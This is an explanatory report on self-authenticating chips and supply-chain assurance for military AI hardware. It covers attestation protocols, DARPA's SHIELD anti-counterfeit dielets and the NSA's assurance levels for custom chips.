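# Self-authenticating microchips for securing military AI data and models

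## What it means for a chip to authenticate itself

A self-authenticating microchip uses a secret key held in its own silicon to prove to another machine which chip it is and what firmware it is running. Firmware is the low-level software that a device runs before anything else. Millions of laptops already carry a chip with this ability. In military AI, the aim is to protect sensor data and model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and an attacker who alters the firmware of the device running it can tamper with its inputs and outputs.

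*Major Concerns About Microelectronics* (Annett, Hanson and Giordano, 2025) calls for "secured, self-authenticating microchips" in military AI. The Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University published this opinion essay in July 2025 with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. The phrase appears once, in a clause about using AI to detect and disrupt an adversary's attempts at influence, and the essay gives no design, protocol or test for such chips. Its main concern is supply, and it cites undocumented communication devices in Chinese-made solar inverters. Its three recommendations are all about where chips come from: making the chips for mission-relevant AI at home, buying abroad only from close defence partners who accept joint inspection rules, and banning offshore production of critical subsystems.

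Where a factory stands and what a chip can prove are separate matters. A chip from a domestic factory can run altered firmware, and a chip from a hostile country can sign a flawless report. It helps to split "self-authenticating" into three claims:

- "I am the chip the maker made." (the identity claim)
- "I am running the firmware you approved." (the firmware claim)
- "Only a chip in that state can use this key." (the key claim)

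Each depends on the one above it. A firmware report is of little use if nobody knows which chip signed it, and restricting a key to approved firmware requires a way to recognise that firmware.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay from bunniestudios, notes that the smallest change to the file produces a completely different hash, and that the hash reveals practically nothing about the file. One common function, SHA-384, produces 48 bytes whether the input is a single page or a complete operating system. A machine can therefore check whether firmware has changed by comparing 48 bytes instead of millions. When a device hashes its firmware or settings before using them, engineers call the result a measurement.

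Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone can't show who sent a message, but a digital signature can. The chip holds a private key, which never leaves it, and a mathematically related public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message, the chip combines the message's hash with the private key. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the private key.

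The checking party also needs to know whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. *DSP0274 1.0.3*, a specification from the industry standards group DMTF, describes the usual arrangement. It defines SPDM, a protocol through which the components of a computer authenticate one another. A certificate authority that the buyer trusts creates a root certificate, and the checking party stores a copy in advance. The root's key signs an intermediate certificate, whose key may sign another, and so on down to the leaf certificate, which contains the public key of one particular chip. The chip carries this certificate chain, and the checking party follows the signatures from the leaf back to the stored root.

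DMTF's rules let a chip hold up to eight such chains, and a system integrator or the buyer's own administrator may fill the spare places. These are useful because a maker's certificate shows that a chip is genuine, which is also true of every chip the maker sold to someone else. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for attestation, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, suggests that owners endorse their own devices so that the checking party accepts only those.

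### Secure boot and measured boot

When a chip powers on, it first runs code in read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. That code and a secret key usually form the root of trust, which every later check relies on and nothing else checks.

In secure boot, the read-only code verifies the maker's signature on the next piece of software before running it, that piece verifies the one after, and so on up to the operating system. If any signature fails, start-up halts, as D'Onghia and Lioy (2026) explain in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*. The check happens entirely inside the device, so an outsider learns nothing from it.

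Measured boot keeps a record instead. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and stores the result where later software cannot erase it. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, describe how the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security coprocessor common in PCs and servers, manages this. It has 24 registers that software cannot write to directly. Software can only "extend" a register:

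new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

Each new register value is computed from the old one, so every measurement affects all later values. If a malicious bootloader gets control, the stage before it has already hashed it into the register. The bootloader can add further measurements, but to restore the clean value it would have to find an input that hashes to that value, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

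Unlike secure boot, measured boot does not stop malicious code from running, but it creates a record of the loaded code that the device can show to others. Many systems use both.

A large quantum computer would break the kinds of signature in general use today, and firmware is hard to update and stays in service for years. D'Onghia and Lioy note that the US National Security Agency has made quantum-resistant firmware signing a priority for this reason. They favour signatures built only from hash functions, because cryptographers understand hash functions well. These signatures are large, however, at between 2,500 and 12,000 bytes each for the two compact schemes they consider and up to about 50,000 bytes for a third.

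### One exchange from start to finish

An attestation is a signed report of a device's identity and measurements. The device sends it to a verifier, which checks the report and decides whether to trust the device. For example, a processor card in a vehicle might ask a server at a headquarters for the key to an encrypted AI model. The server, which holds the key, is the verifier. Under SPDM, which the international standards bodies adopted in *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), the exchange runs as follows.

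1. The two sides agree on algorithms. NVIDIA (2025), for example, specifies SHA-384 for hashing and elliptic-curve signatures on a standard curve called P-384.
2. The server asks for the card's certificate chain, and the card sends it.
3. The server sends a challenge. It contains a nonce, a fresh random number of 32 bytes, and a request for a summary of the card's measurements.
4. The card replies with a hash of its certificate chain, the measurement summary and a 32-byte random number of its own, which prevents the server from tricking it into signing a text of the server's choosing. It strings the messages of the exchange together into a transcript, M1, and adds Signature = Sign(SK, Hash(M1)), where SK is its private key. The nonce and the measurements are both in M1, so one signature covers both.
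5. The server has kept its own copy of the transcript, M2. It computes Verify(PK, Hash(M2), Signature), with the public key PK from the leaf certificate. It follows the certificate chain to the root it already holds. Last, it compares the measurements with its reference values, the known-good measurements that the firmware's supplier has published or handed over.

A counterfeit card can attempt to authenticate in two ways. It can present a copy of a genuine card's certificates, which are not secret, but the signature check fails because the card lacks the matching private key. It can also present certificates created for a key that it does hold. The signature is then valid, but the chain check fails because the chain leads to a root that the server does not recognise.

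Altered firmware on a genuine card passes the signature and certificate chain checks but fails the comparison, because its measurement differs from the reference value. The firmware could report the old hash only if it could reach the signing key or overwrite the stored measurement, and Birkholz and colleagues treat isolation between the part that measures and the part it measures as a basic requirement. Somebody who edits the report on its way to the server also fails, because M2 then differs from M1 and the signature no longer matches.

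Suppose an attacker recorded a good answer last month, before corrupting the card, and replays it today. The recorded signature covers last month's nonce, but the server's transcript contains today's, so the hashes differ and the signature check fails.

A counterfeit can pass all three checks by forwarding the challenge to a genuine card somewhere else and sending back its answer. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between a report and the device it describes. A common solution is for the genuine card to create a new key pair and include the public key in what it signs. The server encrypts its reply with that key, so the counterfeit cannot decrypt it.

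This is also how the key claim usually works at a distance. Birkholz and colleagues describe a nearly identical case, in which a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one already on the device, only after the device passes attestation. The people the manufacturer wants to keep out may include its own customer. The key claim can also work locally, without a server. Windows and Linux computers can unlock an encrypted disk automatically when the TPM's measurements match the expected values. A vehicle without a radio link would need something similar.

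The local form is brittle because any unexpected measurement locks out the rightful owner. Lacko and Švenda recorded the traffic between virtual machines and an emulated TPM across Linux systems released from 2020 to 2025. They found no common pattern in what the systems measured. Even without an attacker, some start-up services measured so inconsistently that they prevented reliable attestation and disk decryption on the affected machines.

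A nonce shows that the card signed after the server sent the challenge, but the measurements it signed may be much older. A card that started up in January can sign January's hashes together with a nonce from June. DMTF allows for devices that cannot measure themselves again while running, and these must be reset before a verifier can get fresh values.

### Four adversaries

How far an attestation can be trusted depends on who is trying to defeat it, and potential attackers have very different capabilities.

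The counterfeiter wants to sell a fake and has no interest in the data. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports counterfeit chips entering global distribution channels. The bunniestudios blog, drawing on a decade of dealing with fakes and undisclosed substitutions, describes how easily someone can buy a product, tamper with it, put it back in its box and return it to the shop. The identity claim is a good defence against fakes, but it does nothing for the many parts that have no key, and a worn-out genuine chip sold as new will still authenticate because it is the chip the maker made.

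A corrupt designer or factory can put a hidden malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, into the chip itself. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), the attacker could be an untrusted foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs), a single rogue process engineer, or someone who intercepts the design files on their way to the foundry. There are many potential attackers, since a semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, according to ACM Queue. Inspection with an electron microscope can reveal altered circuits, but it destroys the chip, so inspectors can only check a sample. An attacker can exploit this by putting the Trojan in only part of a batch, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes. If five chips in a hundred carry the Trojan and inspectors take apart five at random, they miss every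 bad one about 77% of the time.

Someone at the factory has to install each chip's signing key or certify the key the chip generates. A dishonest employee who copies keys at that stage, or gets a false one certified, can build devices that pass the signature and certificate-chain checks and report whatever measurements the verifier expects.

The hostile operator runs the server that holds someone else's model or data. The operator may be a cloud company, a contractor or one bribed administrator, with full control of the operating system and physical access to the machine. Encrypted storage does not help much, since a processor has to decrypt data to work on it. The defence is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of the processor meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Running workloads inside TEEs is called confidential computing,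 and makers of AI processors such as NVIDIA now sell it with attestation. Attestation matters most against this adversary because it lets the model's owner send the decryption key only to a TEE that has proved its state.

An enemy who captures equipment has plenty of time to attack the chip on a bench and can damage it in the process. Birkholz and colleagues list attacks that a highly protected device must withstand, including opening the package, disturbing the power supply or clock to cause errors, and reading secrets from power consumption or radio emissions. Anti-tamper measures, which prevent, detect or respond to such attempts, are a separate discipline from attestation. If they fail and the enemy extracts the signing key, the enemy can sign any report from any computer. The owner can then revoke the certificate, but only after learning of the loss. Giving every chip its own key greatly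 limits the damage, because one captured vehicle then compromises one identity rather than the whole fleet.

Birkholz and colleagues consider it reasonable to trust a device on one's own premises and distrust an identical device in someone else's possession, because physical access greatly changes the odds of compromise.

### Why no chip can vouch for its own design

Two chips can have the same read-only code, the same firmware and equally valid keys, while one also has a few hundred extra transistors that leak its key when a particular pattern of data arrives. When challenged, both chips return valid signatures, valid certificate chains and identical measurements. The measurements match because they cover the firmware, not the circuit. Asking the chip to measure its circuit would not help, because the same circuit would compute the answer.

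In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) gave the classic demonstration in software. He modified a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into something a machine can run, so that it inserted a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. A second modification made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. He could then delete both changes from the source, so that anyone reading it would find nothing wrong, and every new copy of the compiler would still contain them. Thompson expected such bugs to be harder to find at lower levels of a system, and a well-installed one in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, to be "almost impossible to detect".

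Software can be partly verified because many people can independently build a program from its source and compare hashes. bunniestudios argues that no equivalent "hardware hash function" exists for chips. Even when the full manufacturing plans are public, nobody has a practical way to confirm that a billion-transistor processor matches them without destroying it. Compromised hardware could also forge hash results so that bad code looks good. The essay proposes building simple devices around an FPGA, a chip whose logic the owner loads after manufacture, and placing that logic at random so that a factory cannot know which few cells to corrupt. The essay claims only that this makes tampering harder, and the device it describes handles text and voice chat, which is far less demanding than running a large AI model.

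This is true almost by definition for Birkholz and colleagues, who describe a root of trust as the component that someone else has to vouch for because no evidence about it exists. A maker or inspector does this using design records, factory controls and samples examined under a microscope. Annett and colleagues therefore have a stronger case than their one phrase about microchips suggests, because domestic production is relevant to the threat of a corrupt factory, the adversary against which self-authentication is weakest. However, a rogue engineer can work in a domestic plant too.

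## DARPA's SHIELD: a tag chip inside every package

In 2014 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, launched Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD), a programme against counterfeit electronic parts. Many counterfeited parts are too simple to authenticate themselves. A voltage regulator, for example, has no processor or key. SHIELD's solution was to put a second, far smaller chip inside the regulator's package to answer the challenge.

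### Fakes in the military supply chain

The programme followed the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012). Investigators examined transactions from 2009 and 2010 and found about 1,800 cases of suspect counterfeit parts, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). At an earlier hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2011) heard that these cases covered about a million parts. Its staff traced roughly 100 of the cases back through the supply chain, and more than 70% led to China. IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012) lists C-130J and C-27J cargo planes and the Navy's P-8A surveillance plane among the affected aircraft.

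In a smaller test, Congress's auditor, the GAO, bought 13 parts and had full laboratory results for seven when it testified (GAO, 2011). None of the seven was authentic. Three were supposed to be rare or obsolete components (two voltage regulators and an amplifier), and each of the three failed at least three of seven checks.

Nobody has a firm figure for how common counterfeit parts are. Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics* cites a military estimate that up to 15% of spare and replacement parts are counterfeit, but adds that reports of catastrophic failures are hard to find. Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) says no one knows how many counterfeit parts the government uses.

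DARPA distinguished counterfeit parts from clones. In *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, Bernstein, Kane and Lantman define a "clone" as a copy made by somebody other than the original manufacturer. A "counterfeit" comes from the original manufacturer but is sold fraudulently: a used part re-marked as new, a part that failed the maker's tests, or a surplus part that a factory made without a licence. Inspecting the circuit may reveal nothing wrong with a counterfeit, because the circuit is genuine.

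Paperwork is a weak defence too. Bernstein and colleagues trace a Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before final installation, and a forged document at any of those handovers makes the record unreliable. They conclude that the chain of custody is unworkable in a global supply chain, so the remaining option is to test the part itself.

### One check, step by step

DARPA called its tag chip a "dielet". It is 100 micrometres square, about as wide as a human hair, and holds up to 100,000 transistors. It has no battery and no electrical connection to the chip in the same package. DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014) called for each dielet to contain an encryption engine and tamper sensors and to cost less than one cent.

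Before a dielet leaves a trusted facility, it receives a serial number and a secret key, and a server stores a copy of both. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *DTR-SHIELD*, set out the authentication protocol that DARPA then proposed:

1. An inspector holds a probe, attached to a smartphone, against the package. The probe's radio field powers the dielet, which sends its serial number through the phone to the server.
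2. The server looks up the serial number and sends back a nonce, C.
3. The dielet encrypts the nonce and its sensor readings, S, with its secret key K. It returns both results, X = Enc(K, C) and Y = Enc(K, S).
4. The server decrypts X and Y with its own copy of K. If X decrypts to C, the answer came from something that holds the key. If Y also shows no tampering, the part passes.
5. The server sends the result to the phone.

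The chip uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a symmetric cipher that encrypts and decrypts with the same key. The verifier must therefore hold the chip's secret key, not just a public key as in SPDM.

### Two prototypes

Two teams built complete dielets. The research institute SRI International had its version made by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC on a 28-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean newer generations of manufacturing). SRI wrote a 256-bit AES key into each dielet's memory before the dielets were cut from the silicon wafer. Conventional radio tags need an external antenna, but Kane, Braun and colleagues, in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, put two antennas on the dielet. They embedded it in the package of a commercial FPGA, and a complete check took one to two seconds, including communication over the internet with a server in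 Amazon's cloud.

The defence contractor Northrop Grumman used a newer 14-nanometre process for its dielet, according to an engineer's abstract published by CALCE, an electronics research centre at the University of Maryland. Serge Leef, who managed SHIELD for DARPA in its final stages, told AFCEA for *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* that each dielet gets its identity from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns random manufacturing differences into an identifier or key. According to a supplier's announcement on Design & Reuse, however, the Northrop dielet's encryption key is stored in memory that the maker can write only once. Both could be true if the PUF provides the identity and the memory holds the key, but neither account covers how the two relate.

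Northrop's dielet also had a heat sensor, which Sandia National Laboratories was developing. RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) describes a thin film whose electrical resistance changes permanently at around 220 °C. Removing a chip from a scrapped circuit board usually means melting the solder, which requires about that temperature, so a supposedly new part with a changed sensor has probably been used before. Legitimate assembly also heats the part once, so an inspector needs to know whether a manufacturer has already installed it, and ideally how many times it has been heated.

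A third contractor, Draper, worked on that problem and on making dielets hard to move. In *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*, Freifeld and Chaparala describe a sensor that stores electric charge on an isolated piece of the circuit. Heat and X-rays drain the charge even when the dielet has no power. They ran the sensor through repeated soldering cycles, each with about 90 seconds above 200 °C, and measured the remaining voltage. An X-ray dose of 700 rads had about the same effect as one cycle, and a typical three-dimensional X-ray scan delivers nearly 30 times that dose. However, a quarter of a millimetre of Kovar, a metal alloy, would have blocked their test beam completely, so the sensor's response depends on the package around it.

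Draper etched trenches into the dielet's back, leaving only three micrometres of silicon in places, so that it would break on removal. Some of the early trench patterns made the chip stronger instead. The design is difficult because the dielet must also survive insertion and years of normal use.

Tags this small also have a very short range. SHIELD's probe has a range of half a millimetre, according to Scientific American. Another experimental radio chip, 116 micrometres on a side and powered at 5.8 gigahertz, reached one millimetre. Engineers have achieved 50 centimetres without an external antenna, but on a chip of 4.4 square millimetres, 440 times the area of a dielet. At SHIELD's range, an inspector can check a loose part on a bench but not one deep inside an assembled missile.

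### An attack on the protocol

The sensors matter because the obvious way to cheat is to move a dielet from a genuine part to a fake one. DARPA accepted that the sensors would miss some removals, but a counterfeiter who could not tell which removals had been missed would risk exposure with every part sold.

Jin and van Dijk, in *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD*, found that DARPA's protocol let a counterfeiter check whether a dielet had recorded being moved. AES with a fixed key always turns the same input into the same output, so the attacker can send a dielet the same challenge before and after moving it and compare the answers. If they match, the sensor readings encrypted in them have not changed, which tells the attacker that the sensors missed the move. The attacker doesn't need the key to do this. Suppose the sensors catch 90% of removals.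 A counterfeiter who moves 1,000 dielets can throw away the 900 that recorded tampering and sell 100 fakes that will all pass.

Their repair adds a counter that goes up with every check:

R = Enc(K, C followed by counter) XOR S

XOR combines two strings of bits in a way the server can undo. The counter never repeats, so the same sensor readings produce a different answer each time and comparing answers is useless. The repair also cuts the data sent in a check from 448 bits to 258. If the server tries eight counter values, a fake that guesses a 50-bit answer has about an 8/2⁵⁰ chance of passing, or one in 140 trillion.

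The counter creates a different weakness, which Lee and colleagues examined. A dielet advances its counter whenever a nearby phone sends a correctly formatted request, even if the server is not involved. A saboteur can repeat the request until the dielet is more than eight steps ahead of the server, after which the server permanently rejects a good part. Lee and colleagues require the server to prove that it has the key before the dielet advances, which adds at least one encryption and 100 bits to each check.

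Jin and van Dijk analyzed DARPA's example protocol on paper and did not test a finished dielet. It is unclear whether either prototype shared the flaw.

### What a pass establishes

In its launch announcement, DARPA promised "100 percent assurance" against recycled parts, overproduction, test rejects, false markings and clones, including clones with hidden functions. A passing result shows only that something near the probe holds an enrolled key and that its sensors have recorded no tampering. The inspector has to infer that the dielet is still in its original package and that the package contains the right chip.

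Because no wire connects the dielet to its host chip, that inference is weakest against a corrupt factory. If someone alters the host chip during design or manufacture, the dielet still goes into the package afterwards and the part passes every check. Lee and colleagues say their protocol does not cover design, fabrication or assembly. Bernstein and colleagues suggested extending SHIELD to earlier stages by attaching dielets to blank wafers and to the masks that carry a chip's pattern. That could show that the right wafer and mask had reached the factory, but not what the factory did with them.

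Assembly is a weak point even when the factory is trustworthy. In the supply model that SRI presented, a chipmaker sends finished parts to a separate SHIELD facility, which installs the dielets and sends the parts back or onwards. This adds a stop to a supply chain that already has too many, and a fake that enters the batch before installation receives a valid tag.

Fragility may not stop a careful attacker either. *A Packageless Anti Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub THz Wave Scattering* (2024) criticises radio tags that rely on breakable packaging, because an attacker can detach them gently or with a solvent and repair the damage. Its proposed tag instead takes a fingerprint of the bond, from the random spread of the glue and the roughness of the surface beneath, so removing the tag destroys the fingerprint. Nobody has published a comparable removal test on a SHIELD dielet in its package,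 so the criticism is a reason to doubt SHIELD's protection but doesn't prove that it can be defeated.

Some parts will never have a dielet. GAO's three rare or obsolete components are typical of the parts the military struggles to find for old equipment. Often no factory still makes such parts. DARPA allowed for adding dielets to "existing trusted components", but somebody must first establish that an old part can be trusted.

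The server is the most valuable target in the system. A thief who copied its database could build any number of devices that answer correctly for real serial numbers, and they would not need to be tiny or cheap. Signatures would avoid this risk, but they take more circuitry and power. In a 32-nanometre implementation of Jin and van Dijk's design, the AES engine alone filled 55% of the dielet's area. Central checking lets the server detect the same serial number in two places, but a depot or ship without a connection cannot check anything.

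SHIELD authenticates only the identity of the package. A dielet cannot measure the host's firmware or control the host's keys, so an AI processor could load altered firmware and leak its model weights while the dielet beside it still passed authentication.

### After the prototypes

SHIELD was a four-year, $50 million programme. Northrop planned to deliver 1,000 dielets by January 2018, then run trials in which testers would slip counterfeits into a real supply chain, with full production possible in 2019. By January 2019 DARPA was testing two prototypes. Around then, Leef told AFCEA that SHIELD had reached level 6 on the nine-step technology readiness scale, which means a working prototype in a realistic setting. DARPA was looking for organisations to adopt it. Leef mentioned a large defence contractor and a major future weapons platform as possible users, without naming either, and also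 suggested medicines and rare wines as markets.

Leef told AFCEA that a dielet cost less than a penny, compared with 25 cents or more for existing security chips, but one cent was still a goal, as Route Fifty reported. The goal was plausible for the silicon, since a wafer holds about 3.5 million dielets, which would bring in $35,000 at a cent each. It did not include the cost of putting a dielet into every package or running the server for the decades that a weapon stays in service.

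There is no documented deployment of SHIELD. DARPA lists the programme as complete and no longer maintains its page. The page has no results from the planned counterfeit trials and lists no weapon or chipmaker that uses dielets.

Some of the work passed into a successor programme, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS). DARPA announced the AISS research teams on 27 May 2020 (Intelligence Community News, *DARPA selects teams for AISS program*). Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, became a prime contractor for the four-year programme (Synopsys, 2020). Northrop Grumman and IBM used SHIELD as the starting point for a cloud system to manage chips' keys and certificates (All About Circuits).

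AISS addresses the gap between tag and host by building security into the host chip. DARPA's *AISS* describes software that would generate a chip design with one part for ordinary work and another for security, and let the designer balance protection against cost, speed and power. The programme also covers malicious circuits, reverse engineering and leaks through a chip's emissions, as well as supply-chain fraud. Leef wanted such protection to become "as common as fluoride in water". The planned four years ended in 2024, but DARPA's programme page still describes only aims and lists no finished chip or test result. A design tool also cannot protect existing chips, including the old and obsolete parts that counterfeiters find easiest to sell.

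## The Pentagon's assurance levels for custom chips

A chip can sign a flawless report and still contain a hidden circuit, so anyone relying on the report needs a separate reason to trust how the chip was made. The Pentagon gets that assurance by buying from suppliers whose people and processes it has vetted. When it can't do that, it works out which attacks the chip's makers must guard against and collects evidence that they have done so.

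### Trusted suppliers and their limits

The main rule is Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024). It applies to national security systems, a legal term that covers intelligence, military command and weapons, and to other systems that matter to military missions. A programme that wants a chip designed and made to order (an application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC) for such a system must buy it from a supplier that the Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, has accredited as trusted. The agency reviews each accreditation every year.

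Accreditation covers a supplier's "people and processes", according to Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025). Because it does not verify individual chips, a rogue engineer in an accredited plant remains a threat.

Accreditation also can't cover every step of modern chipmaking. A design team typically licenses ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, lays out the chip with commercial software and sends the design to a commercial foundry. Another firm may package the finished chip. Rambus, which sells security designs for chips, notes that the Pentagon increasingly depends on these commercial suppliers, and Instruction 5200.50 states that most of the Pentagon's chips come through a global supply chain.

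Both instructions therefore allow exceptions. If no trusted supplier is available, the head of the military service or agency can approve another after weighing the risks. The 2025 instruction also recognises "evidence-based assurance", which draws on test results, the chip's security features and the programme's plan for managing licensed designs.

The trusted-supplier rule doesn't apply to off-the-shelf chips. Shanahan (2017) said this in a Pentagon briefing on an earlier version of Instruction 5200.44, and the 2024 version still limits the requirement to custom products. A commercial AI processor is therefore exempt, but the programme must still assess the risks of any such processor that is critical to the mission.

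### Three levels, set by the consequences of failure

The National Security Agency (NSA), working with a federation of Pentagon laboratories, defined three levels of assurance in *DoD Microelectronics* (2022). The official who approves a programme's major milestones sets the level for the whole system. Engineers then rate each custom chip by how much its failure would harm the system. In a level 3 aircraft, a chip stays at level 3 if its failure would end the mission. It can drop to level 2 if its failure would cause only acceptable degradation, and to level 1 if the effect would be negligible.

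Engineers can lower a chip's level only after checking what else it could affect. A part that distributes power may be simple, but an attacker who controls it could disable everything it powers. The NSA therefore says a networked component must have at least the same level as any component with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. A custom AI chip that sends targets directly to a fire-control computer would need at least that computer's level.

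The level determines which attacks the programme must defend against. The NSA rates attacks by five factors, three for their cost to the attacker and two for their usefulness:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of system failure | Meaningful loss, but essential military capabilities remain | Grave, but backups can take over | Extremely grave, possibly a threat to the government's existence |
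| Access | One readily available point | One difficult point, or several available ones | Several difficult points |
| Technology | Public tools and research | Not yet public, but practical | Feasible with further development |
| Investment | Up to about six person-years | Up to 50 person-years | A national programme |
| Value of effect | Disables or subverts the system | Plants a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
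| Targetability | Attacker controls target and timing | Attacker can't choose which systems it affects | Blind: attacker can't predict or control the outcome well |

Level 1 covers the cheap, powerful attacks that an adversary is most likely to try. Each higher level includes all the attacks from the levels below it and adds attacks that cost more or achieve less. If an attack exceeds the level 1 limits on even one factor, it belongs to a higher level.

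Some of the thresholds are strict. Any internet-connected network, whatever its defences, counts as a readily available point of access, as does any single American without a security clearance. At level 2, programmes must also consider one corrupt person with a clearance. This goes further than supplier accreditation, which relies heavily on vetting people.

### The 18 categories of compromise

On 25 August 2026 the NSA published a catalogue of threats to ASICs and a guide to countering them at level 1. Guides for levels 2 and 3 are still to come, although the agency's list, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, already includes FPGA guides for all three levels.

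The catalogue sorts threats into 18 categories. The NSA's announcement, carried in IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, names four of them: design requirements, IT systems, design software and third-party design blocks. Rambus gives a fuller account from the level 1 guide, with 17 points where an adversary could interfere:

- Preparation: the design requirements, the IT systems, the design software and the scripts that run it.
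- Design: third-party blocks, the circuit's source code, the netlist (the gates and connections that software generates from that code), the foundry's process data, the physical layout and the tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.
- Manufacturing: wafer production, testing, personalisation, dicing and packaging.
- Afterwards: delivery and user documentation.

MITRE's *Requirements for ASIC Functionality Maliciously Altered*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, describes an adversary who changes a chip's requirements so that the finished chip contains malicious functions. Testing may not reveal them, because engineers test the chip against the altered requirements.

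Personalisation bears most directly on self-authentication, because at this stage the factory writes data particular to each chip, which can include its secret key.

### One threat, rated by the five factors

Suppose an ASIC designer licenses a memory controller, the block that manages traffic between the processor and its memory. Someone at the licensing company has added a hidden circuit that lets an attacker overwrite firmware the chip has already measured when a particular pattern of data arrives. The chip would keep reporting the approved measurement while running the attacker's code.

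The following rating is illustrative. It applies the NSA's 2022 thresholds to this invented case and does not come from the catalogue.

- Access: the licensing company keeps its source code on an internet-connected network, which is one readily available point. Level 1.
- Technology: academics have published designs for hidden circuits, and ordinary design software can insert one. Level 1.
- Investment: two engineers who know the block might need a year, well under six person-years. Level 1.
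- Value of effect: the attacker can take control of the chip. Level 1.
- Targetability: the attacker decides when to send the pattern and to which device. Level 1.

This is a level 1 threat, so a programme at any of the three levels must deal with it. However, the rating depends on assumptions. If the company kept its code on an isolated network, access would be difficult and the threat would move to level 2. If the attacker couldn't send the pattern to chips in the field and instead set them all to fail on a fixed date, it would be a blind attack, which is level 3. The programme may know little about the licensing company's network, so it could easily misjudge whether the threat is level 1 or level 2.

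### Mitigations at level 1

The level 1 guide starts from the existing rule that programmes should use accredited suppliers. Rambus reports that unless accredited suppliers do the entire job, the programme should add its own validation for the steps outside the trusted process. The guide covers planning, purchasing, third-party blocks, design software, protected design environments, role-based access controls, design repositories, testing, and criteria for accepting design files. It offers programmes several options.

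PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* describes the measures most relevant to the altered memory controller. PQShield, which sells cryptographic designs for chips, writes that developers must treat licensed cryptographic blocks as untrusted and have them independently verified. It also mentions source-code audits and layout checks after tapeout. PQShield uses the word "mandates" for the layout checks, but the NSA describes its mitigations as options.

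A source-code audit could expose the hidden circuit, provided the licensing company hands over readable code, which many are reluctant to do. A layout check can reveal a change that someone made after the designers approved the chip, but it would miss this circuit because the designers unknowingly approved it with the rest of the block. Access controls at the chip designer wouldn't help either, since the tampering happened at another company.

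The NSA drew on public use cases and specialists in chip design, manufacturing and supply chains. Its announcement gives no figures for how often the mitigations catch a real hidden circuit.

### What level 1 leaves out, and AI processors built from chiplets

The level 1 guide mainly covers a single die (one piece of silicon) in its own package. According to Rambus, packages with several chips and three-dimensional stacks fall outside the guide's primary scope, though parts of the guidance may still apply. The guide also excludes firmware and software running on the chip. It treats confidentiality as a separate security matter except where it overlaps with assurance.

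The firmware exclusion is a sensible division of labour, since attestation already covers firmware.

The confidentiality exclusion is a bigger problem for model weights, because a chip can work as designed and still reveal secrets through its power consumption. PQShield notes that the threat catalogue addresses attempts to remove protections against such leaks during development. That helps only if the designers included those protections.

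Many AI processors combine several dies, often called chiplets, with stacks of memory in one package. The dies may come from different companies and factories. The weights are stored in the memory stacks and move to the computing dies whenever the model runs. A programme could apply level 1 to each custom die and still know little about the connections between them. A compromised die could copy the weights if an uncompromised computing die doesn't authenticate its neighbours or encrypt what it sends them.

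Rambus argues that good evidence about each component does not show that the combined system is secure. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but it is right. Closing the gap would require evidence about the firm that assembled the package and security between the dies, which could authenticate one another with a protocol like SPDM.

Commercial AI processors have even less coverage, with neither a trusted-supplier rule nor a published guide of this kind. In 2022 the NSA expected guides for off-the-shelf chips at all three levels, but its public list of 14 reports includes none.

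### Anti-tamper policy

The assurance levels cover how a chip is made, whereas anti-tamper policy covers what an enemy can learn from equipment it has obtained. The Pentagon's directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), last amended in 2020, requires programmes to protect "critical program information", the technical details that give an American system its advantage. The aim is to "prevent or delay" an adversary's attempts to copy the system, alter it or develop countermeasures. Delay counts as success because a secret may lose much of its value by the time the enemy extracts it.

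How much protection a system needs depends on how much harm a compromise would cause and how exposed the system will be. Electronics in a guided missile that could land unexploded in enemy territory need more protection than the same electronics in a guarded building at home. Exports also count as exposure. The Air Force, which leads the Pentagon's anti-tamper work, must confirm that a system meets the requirements before it goes abroad.

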